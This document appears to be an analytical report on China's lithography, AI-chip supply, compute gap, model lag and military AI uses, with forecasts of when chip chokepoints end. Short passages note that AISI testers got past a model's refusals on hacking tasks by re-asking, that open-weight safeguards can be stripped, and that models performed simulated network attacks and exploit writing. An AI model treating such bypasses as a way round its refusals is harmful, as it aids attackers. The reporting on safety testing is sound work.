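In July 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun producing immersion DUV machines. Two days later Reuters identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, in an article The Straits Times ran as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Two state-owned shareholders founded Aishengna in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion). The company has no website. Some of its engineers came from the lithography firm SMEE and from Yuliangsheng,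 a start-up that began testing an immersion DUV prototype in 2025. Yuliangsheng is affiliated with SiCarrier, an equipment maker backed by Huawei.

Aishengna planned to deliver its first machines in 2026 to SMIC, CXMT and the chipmaker Hua Hong. Reuters' source called this mass production, though planned output is only about 4 percent of ASML's for 2026 and 15 percent for 2027. The source also expected the machine to need more testing and said it was far from matching ASML's.

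A handful of good machines would still be significant. If a 7 nm wafer needs about 35 immersion exposures and a machine prints 250 wafers an hour for 80 percent of the time, a good but unremarkable rate for ASML, one machine could supply the exposures for about 4,000 wafers a month. At a yield of 40 percent, a wafer gives about 32 working Ascend dies, enough for 16 of Huawei's 910C chips. Huawei reportedly planned to make 600,000 chips in 2026, which would take roughly 3,100 wafers a month, less than one machine's output. A real factory needs several machines for different layers, and most of China's immersion machines make other chips. But the calculation suggests that the machines' quality matters more than their number.

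Analysts at JP Morgan Chase likewise argued that volume manufacturing depends on yield, speed, reliability over thousands of wafers, and how accurately each layer lands on the one below. Misplaced layers matter most with multipatterning, so a machine that makes acceptable 28 nm chips in single exposures could be useless at 7 nm.

One sceptic, Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, said in Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, that China had caused a stir with a DUV machine a few years ago but that he had yet to hear of a factory using it for mass production. The Chinese factories that receive Aishengna's machines will still need foreign materials. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese firms supply less than 1 percent of the light-sensitive resist for immersion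 machines.

### The 15-watt EUV light source

China's EUV work is at a much earlier stage, and the prototype machine Reuters reported in December 2025 was still years from production. In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, publicly showed a prototype of one component, the light source, and said 90 percent of the light source's parts were Chinese. It produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production, according to Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*.

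The power of the light source determines how many wafers a machine can print an hour, because the resist needs a fixed dose of light. ASML's first machines for commercial production had sources of about 250 watts and printed some 125 wafers an hour. Its sources have since reached 500 watts or more. With a 15-watt source, each exposure would take nearly 17 times as long as at 250 watts, and the machine might print ten wafers an hour. Chipmakers would not buy a machine that slow, though a government might pay for a few to make a small number of important chips.

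Engineers quote a light source's power at the point where light passes into the rest of the machine, because much of what the plasma emits never reaches that point. The light then bounces off a series of mirrors, each of which reflects at most about 70 percent. After ten reflections, about 3 percent is left for the wafer. If Chinese mirrors reflected only 65 percent each, ten of them would pass on 1.3 percent, and the machine would need a source more than twice as strong to work at the same speed.

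The source must also keep running. As it fires at tin droplets, tin spatters onto the nearest mirror, which reflects less light until hydrogen gas or a technician cleans it. A factory loses production whenever the source stops, so chipmakers want EUV machines to be available about 90 percent of the time. ASML's were available roughly 85 percent of the time when commercial production began in 2019. Running a laboratory source at its rated power for an hour is a much easier test, as was reaching the WS-6 engine's target thrust on the ground.

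It is hard to tell from a 15-watt light source how many years China is behind ASML. ASML's machines had sources of about 10 watts around 2011, eight years before commercial production. But an analyst cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* compares China's work as a whole to ASML's 15 years before commercial production. Both comparisons could be right, because a light source can be more advanced than the mirrors, wafer stage and other systems around it. Chinese engineers also know that the method works, which ASML's engineers did not know in 2004.

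The Korean experts Jo interviewed offered political reasons for showing the source now. Ahn thought China might want to persuade Washington and its allies that the restrictions were pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University pointed to pressure on state-funded projects to show results. Both explanations are plausible for any Chinese announcement of this kind, including the one about DUV machines, although that report came from unnamed sources, not the company.

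### Five dates for five products

The table applies the same five milestones as for the engines.

| Product | First working prototype | First use in service | Volume production | End of imports | Equality with the best foreign product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm chips from SMIC | 2021 or earlier | 2021, for mining bitcoin | 2023, for phones | Not yet | No; leaders reached 2 nm in 2025 |
| Ascend AI chips made in China | 2019, made in Taiwan | About 2023 | 2024–25, with low yields | Not yet | No |
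| High-bandwidth memory | About 2024, by press reports | 2026, if Huawei kept to its plan | Unconfirmed | Legal sales of separate stacks ended in 2024 | No |
| Immersion DUV machine | 2025 | Unconfirmed; deliveries due in 2026 | Not yet | Not yet | No |
| EUV machine | Reported in December 2025 | Not yet | Not yet | ASML never sold one to China | No |

Chinese chips have advanced much further than Chinese chipmaking machines. Chinese firms produce 7 nm chips in volume, while the country's own DUV machine has only just reached its first customers, if it has reached them at all. Similarly, China had modern fighters in service long before it had its own engines for them. Foreign suppliers filled the gap in both cases.

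### Stockpiles, licensed sales, smuggling and rented computers

Chinese chipmakers stockpiled equipment while they could. CSIS found from the financial accounts of the world's six largest toolmakers that their sales in China grew both before and after the controls. The three American toolmakers' sales in China outpaced their sales in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024. Allen's explanation is that Chinese factories bought early because they expected tighter rules. In July 2024 the heads of the Dutch toolmakers ASML and ASM said that Chinese customers would soon buy less because they were struggling to "digest" what they had. Some of the machines had probably not been installed yet.

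Stockpiled lithography machines stay useful longer than stockpiled AI chips. A machine can run for decades if its owner can get parts, whereas an AI chip falls behind within a few years as Nvidia releases better ones. China's stock of DUV machines could therefore support production at 7 nm well into the 2030s. The servicing clause in the MATCH Act would make that stock wear out sooner.

Legal sales have been China's largest source of foreign AI chips. Nvidia's revenue from China, including Hong Kong, was about $17 billion in the year to January 2025, when it could sell only the weakened models. Smugglers handled smaller but substantial amounts. AppleInsider's *Nvidia's chip smuggling scandal goes deeper than Jensen Huang* (2026) puts one alleged scheme at $2.5 billion. A headline on the page of The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* refers to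 more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China through the contacts of a former executive of a Singapore company. The two sums may overlap. At $30,000 to $40,000 a chip, $7 billion would buy 175,000 to 230,000 chips, which is close to the American estimate of Huawei's total output in 2025.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed chips were being smuggled. He blamed a complicated supply chain, in which other companies build Nvidia's chips into computers and sell them on. DeepSeek reportedly used thousands of smuggled chips to develop one of its models. It did not answer a request for comment at the time. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the news agency AFP that Chinese companies were still training their models on Nvidia's best chips.

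Chinese companies could rent chips abroad without bringing them into China. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said in the summer of 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. The November rule seems to have closed much of this market quickly, since eNCA reports that it has largely cut off Chinese AI companies from newer and more powerful chips. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, called the mood in the industry "worried".

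China's access to foreign chips is less secure than its access to Russian engines was. Russia stood outside the Western embargo and wanted to sell. Most of China's foreign computing power comes from Nvidia, an American company, and Washington can tighten the rules at any time. Operators of data centres abroad can also cut off a customer overnight, whereas an air force keeps the engines it has bought. However, Washington has twice reopened legal sales of chips, which Western governments did not do for fighter engines.

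### Whether controls speed up home production

Chinese toolmakers' sales have grown fast, as Baums would expect if the controls gave them the customers they had lacked. Tom's Hardware reported in August 2026 that they now outsell KLA, an American toolmaker, in equipment for etching and deposition, the steps that remove material from a wafer and add new layers to it. But KLA mainly sells inspection equipment, so a comparison with Lam Research or Applied Materials, the American leaders in etching and deposition, would be more informative.

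Game theory helps to show when Baums would be right. In a simple model, the seller decides how much to restrict, and the buyer's government then decides whether to pay for a home-made substitute. It will pay if the loss it expects from being cut off is greater than the cost of developing the part. With invented figures:

- Being cut off without a substitute would cost the buyer 100.
- Developing one costs 40 while foreign firms still sell components and advice, and 70 once they stop.
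- With open supply, the buyer sees a 10 percent chance of a cutoff. Its expected loss is 10, so it keeps importing.
- After the seller punishes one firm, the buyer sees a 60 percent chance. Its expected loss is 60, so it develops the part, with foreign help, for 40.
- After a complete cutoff, the loss of 100 is certain. The buyer still develops the part, but it has to pay 70 and probably needs longer.

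In the model, the seller does worst by threatening a cutoff, because the threat gives the buyer a reason to develop the part itself and leaves it the means to do so. A complete cutoff also gives the buyer a reason to develop the part but makes the work harder. Whether a complete cutoff speeds up or delays the home-made part depends on how much foreign help contributed, so the model alone can't be used to predict the effect.

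In April 2018 the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, from American chips. The next month Pony Ma, chairman of the internet company Tencent, said the case had made China's dependence clear. In 2019 Yangtze Memory Technologies, a leading memory maker, assigned more than 800 of its own and its suppliers' staff to replacing American equipment, although no significant American control applied to it yet. Until October 2022, American companies could still legally sell components and expert advice to Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment. Allen, writing for CSIS, suggests as a plausible but unproven reading of the data that the controls of 2018 to 2020 strengthened China's motive to replace American technology without making help harder to get, while those of 2022 and 2023 did make it harder.

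His main objection to the argument for acceleration is that China's drive for self-reliance began years earlier. A state plan of 2006 already called for self-sufficiency in chip technology. A roadmap published in September 2015 set these goals for equipment:

- Chinese firms would supply half of the 90 nm lithography machines by 2020.
- China would make its own immersion DUV machines by 2025.
- It would make its own EUV machines by 2030.

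SMEE has made no commercial sales of its 90 nm machine, so China missed the first goal. Aishengna started production in 2026, more than a year after the deadline for immersion machines. Chinese lithography is therefore behind the schedule China set before the controls. That weakens the claim that the controls brought it forward, although government targets are often unrealistic, and China might have missed this one by more if imports had stayed secure.

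Allen also compares industries. China came to dominate the manufacture of solar cells and solar-cell equipment without any American controls. Tesla helped China's electric-car suppliers grow by opening a factory in Shanghai, which now buys more than 95 percent of its parts from local suppliers. Allen cites a 2024 review by the research firm Bernstein, which found that China was likely to beat the targets it set in 2015 for chip design and manufacturing but might miss those for equipment and materials. Allen concludes that a product's complexity predicts China's progress better than the presence of controls does. The history of jet engines fits this conclusion well.

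Some of Allen's evidence is weaker. He cites the $1.3 billion in state support that Naura, a leading Chinese toolmaker, received in 2021, before the Biden administration's controls. But that was three years after the ZTE case, which he describes as a turning point. He also shows that research spending by the eight largest listed toolmakers grew very quickly both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. His figures leave out SMEE and Huawei's equipment companies, which do not publish their research spending. The controls are most likely to have sped up work at these companies, since SMEE and an affiliate of a Huawei-backed firm made the Chinese-made immersion machine.

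Chinese toolmakers supplied 9.6 percent of the chipmaking equipment bought in China in 2023 according to CSIS, or 15 percent according to Bernstein, almost all of it for older generations of chip. The controls probably brought forward Chinese etching and deposition tools by a year or two, since factories can try cheaper local machines for these steps at modest risk. The controls also gave Chinese chipmakers a strong reason to test a poor domestic immersion lithography machine, but developing one had been official policy since 2015 and the machine still came late, so any acceleration was probably small.

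The MATCH Act would test Baums's argument more severely. *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026) reports analysts' view that China's new machines do not endanger ASML's dominance unless the United States intervenes. Chinese factories have little reason to use Aishengna's machines for important work while they can buy ASML's. If Congress stopped those sales, the factories would have to use the domestic machines and help improve them, much as Shenyang's engineers improved the WS-10 by flying it. In the meantime, they would make fewer and worse chips.

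## How much a chip shortage slows AI and its military use

The lack of a good engine held back China's engine makers for decades, but it delayed the first squadrons of most of its fighters by a few years at most. A similar comparison is possible for AI, where the withheld part is the advanced chip and the capability is the model and whatever a military can do with it. Analysts measure the supply of chips as compute, the amount of calculation available for training or running AI models. China has roughly a seventh of the American supply of compute, yet its best models trail the best public American ones by only about three to seven months.

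### The hardware gap

Nobody publishes a count of China's AI chips, so researchers have to infer it. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) does this for a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in China. Cottier and Bye work with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the chips and money behind AI. They used satellite photographs of the cooling units on each building to estimate how much power the computers inside could use. They then matched the buildings to Huawei's estimated chip sales, allowing four months between sale and use, and concluded that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs were running there.

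Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into "H100-equivalents" by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. A 910C counts as 0.76, and Nvidia's newer B200 as about 2.5. Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that Horinger will have 141,000 in early 2028, which would be an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

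The national gap is smaller. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72 percent of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself, a ratio of about seven to one. Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That was about 3 percent of the world's stock and about a third of China's, which implies that China had roughly two million in total. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone has about five million, and Colossus 2 now holds more than half as much as all of China did then.

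China has enough data centres for AI but too few chips. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in China, against 56 in the United States. But Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia this year. Without foreign memory, the fraction could fall to about a hundredth by 2028. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, but its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine. Multiplying the two 2028 figures gives a gap of about a hundred times.

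### The gap between models

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind public closed models. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a public closed model had reached the same score on an index of many tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model.

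The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Amazon can buy all the Nvidia chips it can afford, yet it sits between the leaders and Moonshot's rivals, which shows that access to chips does not by itself put a company near the front.

Other measures give different gaps. On a second index, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked second to Claude Opus 5.5 when it appeared in October (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Epoch AI, which compares Chinese and American models, both open and closed, finds an average gap of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The gap also widens and narrows in cycles. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that open models matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after its release. By then OpenAI had launched o1, the first of a new type of model that reasons at length before answering.

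The gap is wider in cyberattack skills, which matter more to a military than the average of many tests.

- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind in October 2026.
- Earlier in the year, the UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).
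- British and American government testers also assessed Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). It scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

Raschka puts Kimi K3 only 95 days behind when it was released, so a model can look close on general tests and still be far behind at hacking.

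| What is compared | China's position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Huawei's output of AI compute, against Nvidia's | About 1/25 |
| Horinger, against the largest American site | About 1/14 |
| All AI compute acquired since 2022 | About 1/7 |
| All data-centre capacity | Over 2/5 |
| Best open-weight model, general tests | About 3 months behind |
| Best open-weight model, cyber tests | 6–7 months behind |

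### Turning a compute ratio into a lag

A simple formula gives the lag one would expect from the hardware alone. Suppose the compute that leading developers use for training grows by a factor g each year, and a rival always has 1/R of it. The leaders had the rival's present amount L years ago, when their compute was smaller by a factor of g multiplied by itself L times. That factor equals R, so

lag in years = ln R ÷ ln g

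With R = 10 and g = 4, the lag is 2.30 ÷ 1.39, or about 1.7 years. The lag also equals the number of doublings in R multiplied by the time the frontier takes to double.

Estimates of the growth rate differ. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* cites studies in which the computing demand of large AI models doubles every six to ten months, so g is between 2.3 and 4. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers 500 systems built since 2019, found that their performance doubled every nine months.

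| Rival's compute | Frontier doubles every 6 months | Every 9 months | Every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/7 (national totals) | 17 months | 25 months | 28 months |
| 1/10 | 20 months | 30 months | 33 months |
| 1/14 (largest sites) | 23 months | 34 months | 38 months |
| 1/25 (Huawei and Nvidia output) | 28 months | 42 months | 46 months |

A given shortage ratio, R, delays the rival less when the frontier grows faster. Doubling R adds only six to ten months, because the lag depends on the logarithm of R.

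The lag stays constant only while the leaders' compute and the rival's grow at the same rate. If the leaders quadruple their compute each year and the rival triples its own, the lag grows by about two and a half months every year. If China had to rely entirely on Huawei, a fall in Huawei's output from 4 percent of Nvidia's to 1 percent would eventually add two doublings to the compute gap, or 12 to 20 months to the lag.

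### Why the observed gap is smaller

The formula gives a lag of 17 months or more, but Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. One would expect that lag from a rival with about half the leaders' compute, not a seventh of it.

Part of the difference comes from shared methods. Better training techniques get more out of each unit of compute, and researchers learn of them through papers, gossip and job changes. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding model, within seven months of its release, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If new methods tripled the output of each unit of compute every year, the leaders' effective compute would grow twelvefold a year instead of fourfold. A rival with a tenth of the compute would then be 11 months behind instead of 20 if it learned every method immediately, and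 14 months behind if it learned them six months late.

Shared progress in methods shortens the lag even if it favours neither side, because the same gap in compute amounts to fewer months when the whole field moves faster. Epoch AI doubts that copying helps much, because methods flow in both directions, and it is right that a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold if both sides use the same method.

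Chinese developers can also ask a strong American model millions of questions and train their own models on the answers, a practice often called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI guesses, from patchy evidence, that distillation can cut the compute needed severalfold. If it cut compute by a factor of three, the 11 months above would fall to six, and the 14 months to between eight and nine. These figures are close to the observed seven months, but other combinations of assumptions would fit equally well.

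Small models learn only some of a larger model's abilities through distillation. The smallest model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs solved 29 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems, against 80 percent for R1. Models also need long practice by trial and error to carry out tasks with many steps, which may be why the gap is wider for hacking. Brookings, a Washington think tank, argues that Kimi K3 came too close to the leading models for distillation to be the whole explanation, and also credits Chinese talent and spending.

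National totals also overstate the difference in what each side can put into one model. Epoch AI notes that the leading American developers use only part of the world's AI compute, since much of it serves advertising, search and other customers. Training a single model takes less still. An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion calculations a second in the format commonly used for training. At a third of its peak speed, Horinger could do as much calculation in two days as Epoch AI estimates went into R1. A government that wanted one very strong model could devote a whole site to it for months.

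So far China has not concentrated its compute in this way. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Developers use most of their compute for experiments, which are hard to skip because someone has to find out which methods work.

Foreign chips are the simplest part of the explanation, and the reason China's national ratio is about one to seven instead of closer to one to 25. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million Nvidia H200s would exceed what China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. But Parekh (2026), in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, notes that Washington and the American developers acted against smuggling, renting and distillation all at once in November 2026, and illustrates the change with an American lead that grows from between three and six months to nine months.

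Finally, the public gap leaves out models that American companies have not released. Raschka acknowledges that developers may have reached each score earlier in private. If American companies typically use a model internally for three months before selling it, a public gap of three months is actually a gap of six. Keeping the best models private also prevents rivals from training on their answers.

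The controls cannot have caused all of the remaining gap. Chinese developers would probably have trailed by some months even with unrestricted access to chips, since American companies had more money, more experience and first choice of researchers. Unless China would otherwise have taken the lead, the controls have so far delayed the capability of its AI models by at most about seven months, based on public evidence, or perhaps ten if unreleased models are included.

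### Running models is different from training them

The logarithm in the formula applies to how good a model is, not to how many copies a country can run. A country with a tenth of the compute can run about a tenth as many copies of a given model, or serve a tenth as many people. Learning the leaders' methods does not remove that disadvantage, because the leaders can use the same methods to run their own models with less compute.

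*China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) reports that this shortage led Moonshot to stop taking new subscriptions three days after it launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei postponed selling its AI chips worldwide because Chinese customers wanted more than it could make. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies also earn only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they have less to spend on the next model.

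### Many weak chips instead of a few good ones

A data centre can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, but a fighter has room for only one or two engines of a fixed size. On paper, the 105,000 Ascend 910Cs at Horinger have about as much computing power as 32,000 B200s.

The substitution uses more power and costs more money. Huawei's Horinger site uses about 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion, or 2.1 kilowatts and $79,000 for each H100-equivalent. In March 2025 the original Colossus, SpaceX's older site, had 200,000 chips, needed 300 megawatts and had $7 billion of hardware, or 1.5 kilowatts and $35,000 a chip. Horinger's figure probably includes buildings as well as hardware, but the site clearly costs a good deal more for the same compute. China has plenty of electricity, however, and a government willing to subsidise chips. ICDS (2025), an Estonian defence institute, describes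 a state programme to build data centres in the country's interior, where power is cheap.

Networking is a harder problem. Chips that train one model together must constantly exchange results, and the more chips there are, the longer each spends waiting. Huawei addresses this by joining 15,488 chips into one cluster with optical links, Shilov reports. More chips also mean more breakdowns. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a site with 105,000 of them would have a failure every 25 minutes, and one with 32,000 B200s would have one about every 80 minutes. Engineers save the model's state often and restart from the last save, so each failure loses only minutes of work.

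Software is another obstacle to training AI on Chinese chips. Epoch AI calls the programming tools for these chips bug-prone and poorly documented. It expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them, but accepts that they can train on Chinese ones at a higher price.

A chip shortage is easier to work around than an engine shortage, but the best chips also improve much faster than the best engines. The J-11B fighter entered service with an engine about 25 years behind its Russian counterpart and was still useful. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* found that the speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chip doubles every 1.43 years, so a chip five years behind is about 11 times slower. The paper also estimates that a proposed loosening of American rules would cut the gap between the best chips on open sale and the best China may buy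 from 23.6 times to 3.54. At Nvidia's pace of improvement, that would shorten the lag from about six and a half years to a little over two and a half.

### Military uses that need a lot of compute, and those that do not

The Chinese military's documented uses of AI are mostly modest. In November 2024 Reuters described ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions. Its makers, who included researchers from the Academy of Military Science, the army's leading research institute, adapted an early version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. That version has 13 billion parameters and can run on a single H100. Reuters found no sign that units were using ChatBIT. In October 2025 Reuters reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had used DeepSeek's model to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Researchers at CSET,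 a research centre at Georgetown University, found 97 AI chips in the Chinese military's public purchase records in 2022, nearly all American designs. The records are incomplete, but so few chips suggest small projects.

Target recognition on board a drone needs the least computing power. A program that picks out vehicles in video can run on a chip that draws between a few watts and a few tens of watts, and the drone's battery and weight limits allow little more. An H100, a data-centre chip, draws up to 700 watts. Manufacturers sell suitable chips in large numbers for cars and cameras, so controls on data-centre chips hardly affect this use.

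Large-scale planning is at the other extreme. A staff that wanted thousands of copies of a strong model to read intercepted messages, propose operations and test them against one another would need compute in proportion to the number of copies. Even here, a national chip shortage need not become a military one, because Beijing could put the military first when it rations chips, as Moscow did with computers. One percent of China's two million H100-equivalents is 20,000, far more than any published Chinese military project has used.

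Cyber operations depend more on a model's quality than on its price. One AISI test requires a model to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best open model at the time, GLM-5.2, got as far as an American model less than seven months older. A long attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the American models. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, but that model did not get as far. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

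At such prices, a state short of chips can still attack, but the shortage can keep its model several months behind the defender's, so that defenders find and repair the flaws first. That advantage disappears if the attacker can use the leading model. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations and that the model had done most of the work. The group needed accounts rather than chips, and Anthropic could close those accounts.

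| Military use | What it needs | Probable effect of having a seventh of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Target recognition on a drone | A small chip on board | Almost none |
| Question answering, sorting documents and images | One or a few servers | Small |
| Cyber operations | The best model available | Six or seven months behind in skill |
| Planning with thousands of copies | A large share of a big data centre | Small if the military has priority, otherwise about a seventh as many copies |

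The last column is a judgement based on the evidence above and on the assumption that foreign chips, shared methods and distillation will keep helping China about as much as they have so far.

### What a released model gives to other states and groups

Each jet engine has to be built, but anyone can copy a model's weights in hours. On the day a Chinese company releases an open-weight model, a state with no chip industry or AI researchers can therefore have a model about three months behind the public frontier. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models took the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

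Running one copy of a model takes little hardware. Ergo's roughly 1.1 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill the memory of 14 H100s, which would cost perhaps half a million dollars. The American rule on remote access starts at the equivalent of about 760 H100s, so it would not cover this use. Epoch AI found in 2025 that smaller models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

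The developer also cannot take back a released model. AISI points out that users can remove the model's safeguards and run it on unmonitored private systems. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused to help with AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals just by asking again.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) concludes that technological leads in AI do not last, citing a gap between American and Chinese systems that fell from nine to two percent in 13 months. Later evidence supports him on the ability to use a model of a given quality, but not on compute, where the American lead is large and, by Epoch AI's projections for Huawei, likely to grow. A state that downloads Kimi can run some copies of it, but needs a great many chips to train a successor or run a million copies.

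The spread of AI to other states and groups therefore depends less on chip controls than on whether a few companies keep publishing their weights. Companies have changed their policies before. Meta moved away from open releases after years of promoting them, and Baidu, a Chinese company that had favoured closed models, began releasing open ones after DeepSeek's success with R1. Slowing China's developers would only slightly slow those who rely on their releases. If no Chinese company had published a model, the best one available to download on 3 December 2026 would have been Amazon's Ergo, which was 84 days further behind than Kimi.

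## Forecasts of when the chip chokepoints will end

China will be short of computing power until it can buy or make enough good chips. Washington can tighten the rules on buying them, so the most important date is when Chinese factories will have good lithography machines of their own. Forecasts of that date range from 2028 to the 2040s, largely because forecasters answered different questions.

### ASML's history as a base rate

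Hamish Low, Joshua Turner and Romeo Dean published the most detailed forecast in June 2026, for the AI Futures Project. They started by assuming that China would take as long to develop each machine as ASML and its industry did. This base rate rests on a single company's experience.

The forecasts cover two milestones, both of which require large-scale commercial use and not just a prototype: Chinese immersion DUV machines that can make 7 nm chips, and Chinese EUV machines that can make 5 nm chips.

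They then calculated dates in two ways. The first starts from the year China began work on a technology and adds the years that technology originally took to reach commercial maturity. The second matches China's best machine to an old ASML machine and adds the years ASML needed to advance from that machine.

| Machine and method | Time it took abroad | Added to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV, from the start | 30 years, from Nikon's first research machine (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm chips (2018) | Founding of the Chinese firm SMEE, 2002 | 2032 |
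| DUV, from the start | 27 years, from ASML's first DUV machine (1991) to the same chips | SMEE's first DUV machine, 2011 | 2038 |
| DUV, matching machines | 8 years, from ASML's 2007 machines to a model capable of 7 nm (2015) | Chinese prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
| DUV, matching machines | 11 years, from the 2007 machines to TSMC's 7 nm chips | Chinese prototype, 2025 | 2036 |
| EUV, from the start | 23 years, from the American research consortium (1997) to 5 nm chips (2020) | Beijing's plan of 2015 | 2038 |
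| EUV, from the start | The same 23 years | Serious Chinese work, 2021 | 2044 |
| EUV, matching machines | 12 years, from ASML's 2008 demonstration tool to 5 nm chips | Chinese prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
| EUV, matching machines | 14 years, from the 2006 tool | Chinese prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

Low, Turner and Dean conclude that forecasts should start from the mid-2030s for DUV and the late 2030s for EUV, and that predicting either in the 2020s requires a strong justification.

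The ranges understate the uncertainty because they reflect doubt only about which start date to use, while every row assumes that China progresses at ASML's speed. If China progressed one and a half times as fast, it would have matching EUV machines in 2033 or 2034. At half ASML's speed, it would have them in about 2050.

The DUV rows can be checked against actual events. ASML shipped its first immersion machine in 2004, 16 years after Nikon's research machine and 13 years after its own first DUV machine. On the same schedule, a Chinese immersion machine would have arrived in 2018 counting from SMEE's founding, or in 2024 counting from its first DUV machine. Chinese chipmakers began testing one in 2025, seven years after the first date and one year after the second, so 2038 is a better estimate than 2032.

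However, part of those 27 or 30 years was waiting. ASML had no reason to build a machine for 7 nm chips before its customers wanted them, and those customers moved from one generation to the next on their own schedule. China already wants 7 nm chips, so it doesn't face the same wait. The 23 years that EUV took are a better guide to technical difficulty, because chipmakers wanted EUV enough that Intel, Samsung and TSMC invested in ASML to keep the work going.

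### Reasons to expect it sooner or later

Low, Turner and Dean list many reasons these dates could shift but do not say how many years any of them would add or subtract. The dates could come earlier because Chinese engineers know which approach worked. ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its light source before it settled on tin, and China can skip that step. China can also hire people who have done the work. Sources in China's EUV project told Reuters that the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees. Liang Mong Song, an engineer who had worked at TSMC and Samsung, raised SMIC's yield on 14 nm chips from 3 to 95 percent in less than a year.

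The project also uses parts from old ASML machines, some bought second-hand by intermediary companies. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and try to rebuild them. A state fund has some $48 billion to invest in chipmaking, including lithography. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing are trying to make EUV light with a particle accelerator, which might avoid ASML's method altogether, but Low, Turner and Dean advise heavy scepticism about that possibility.

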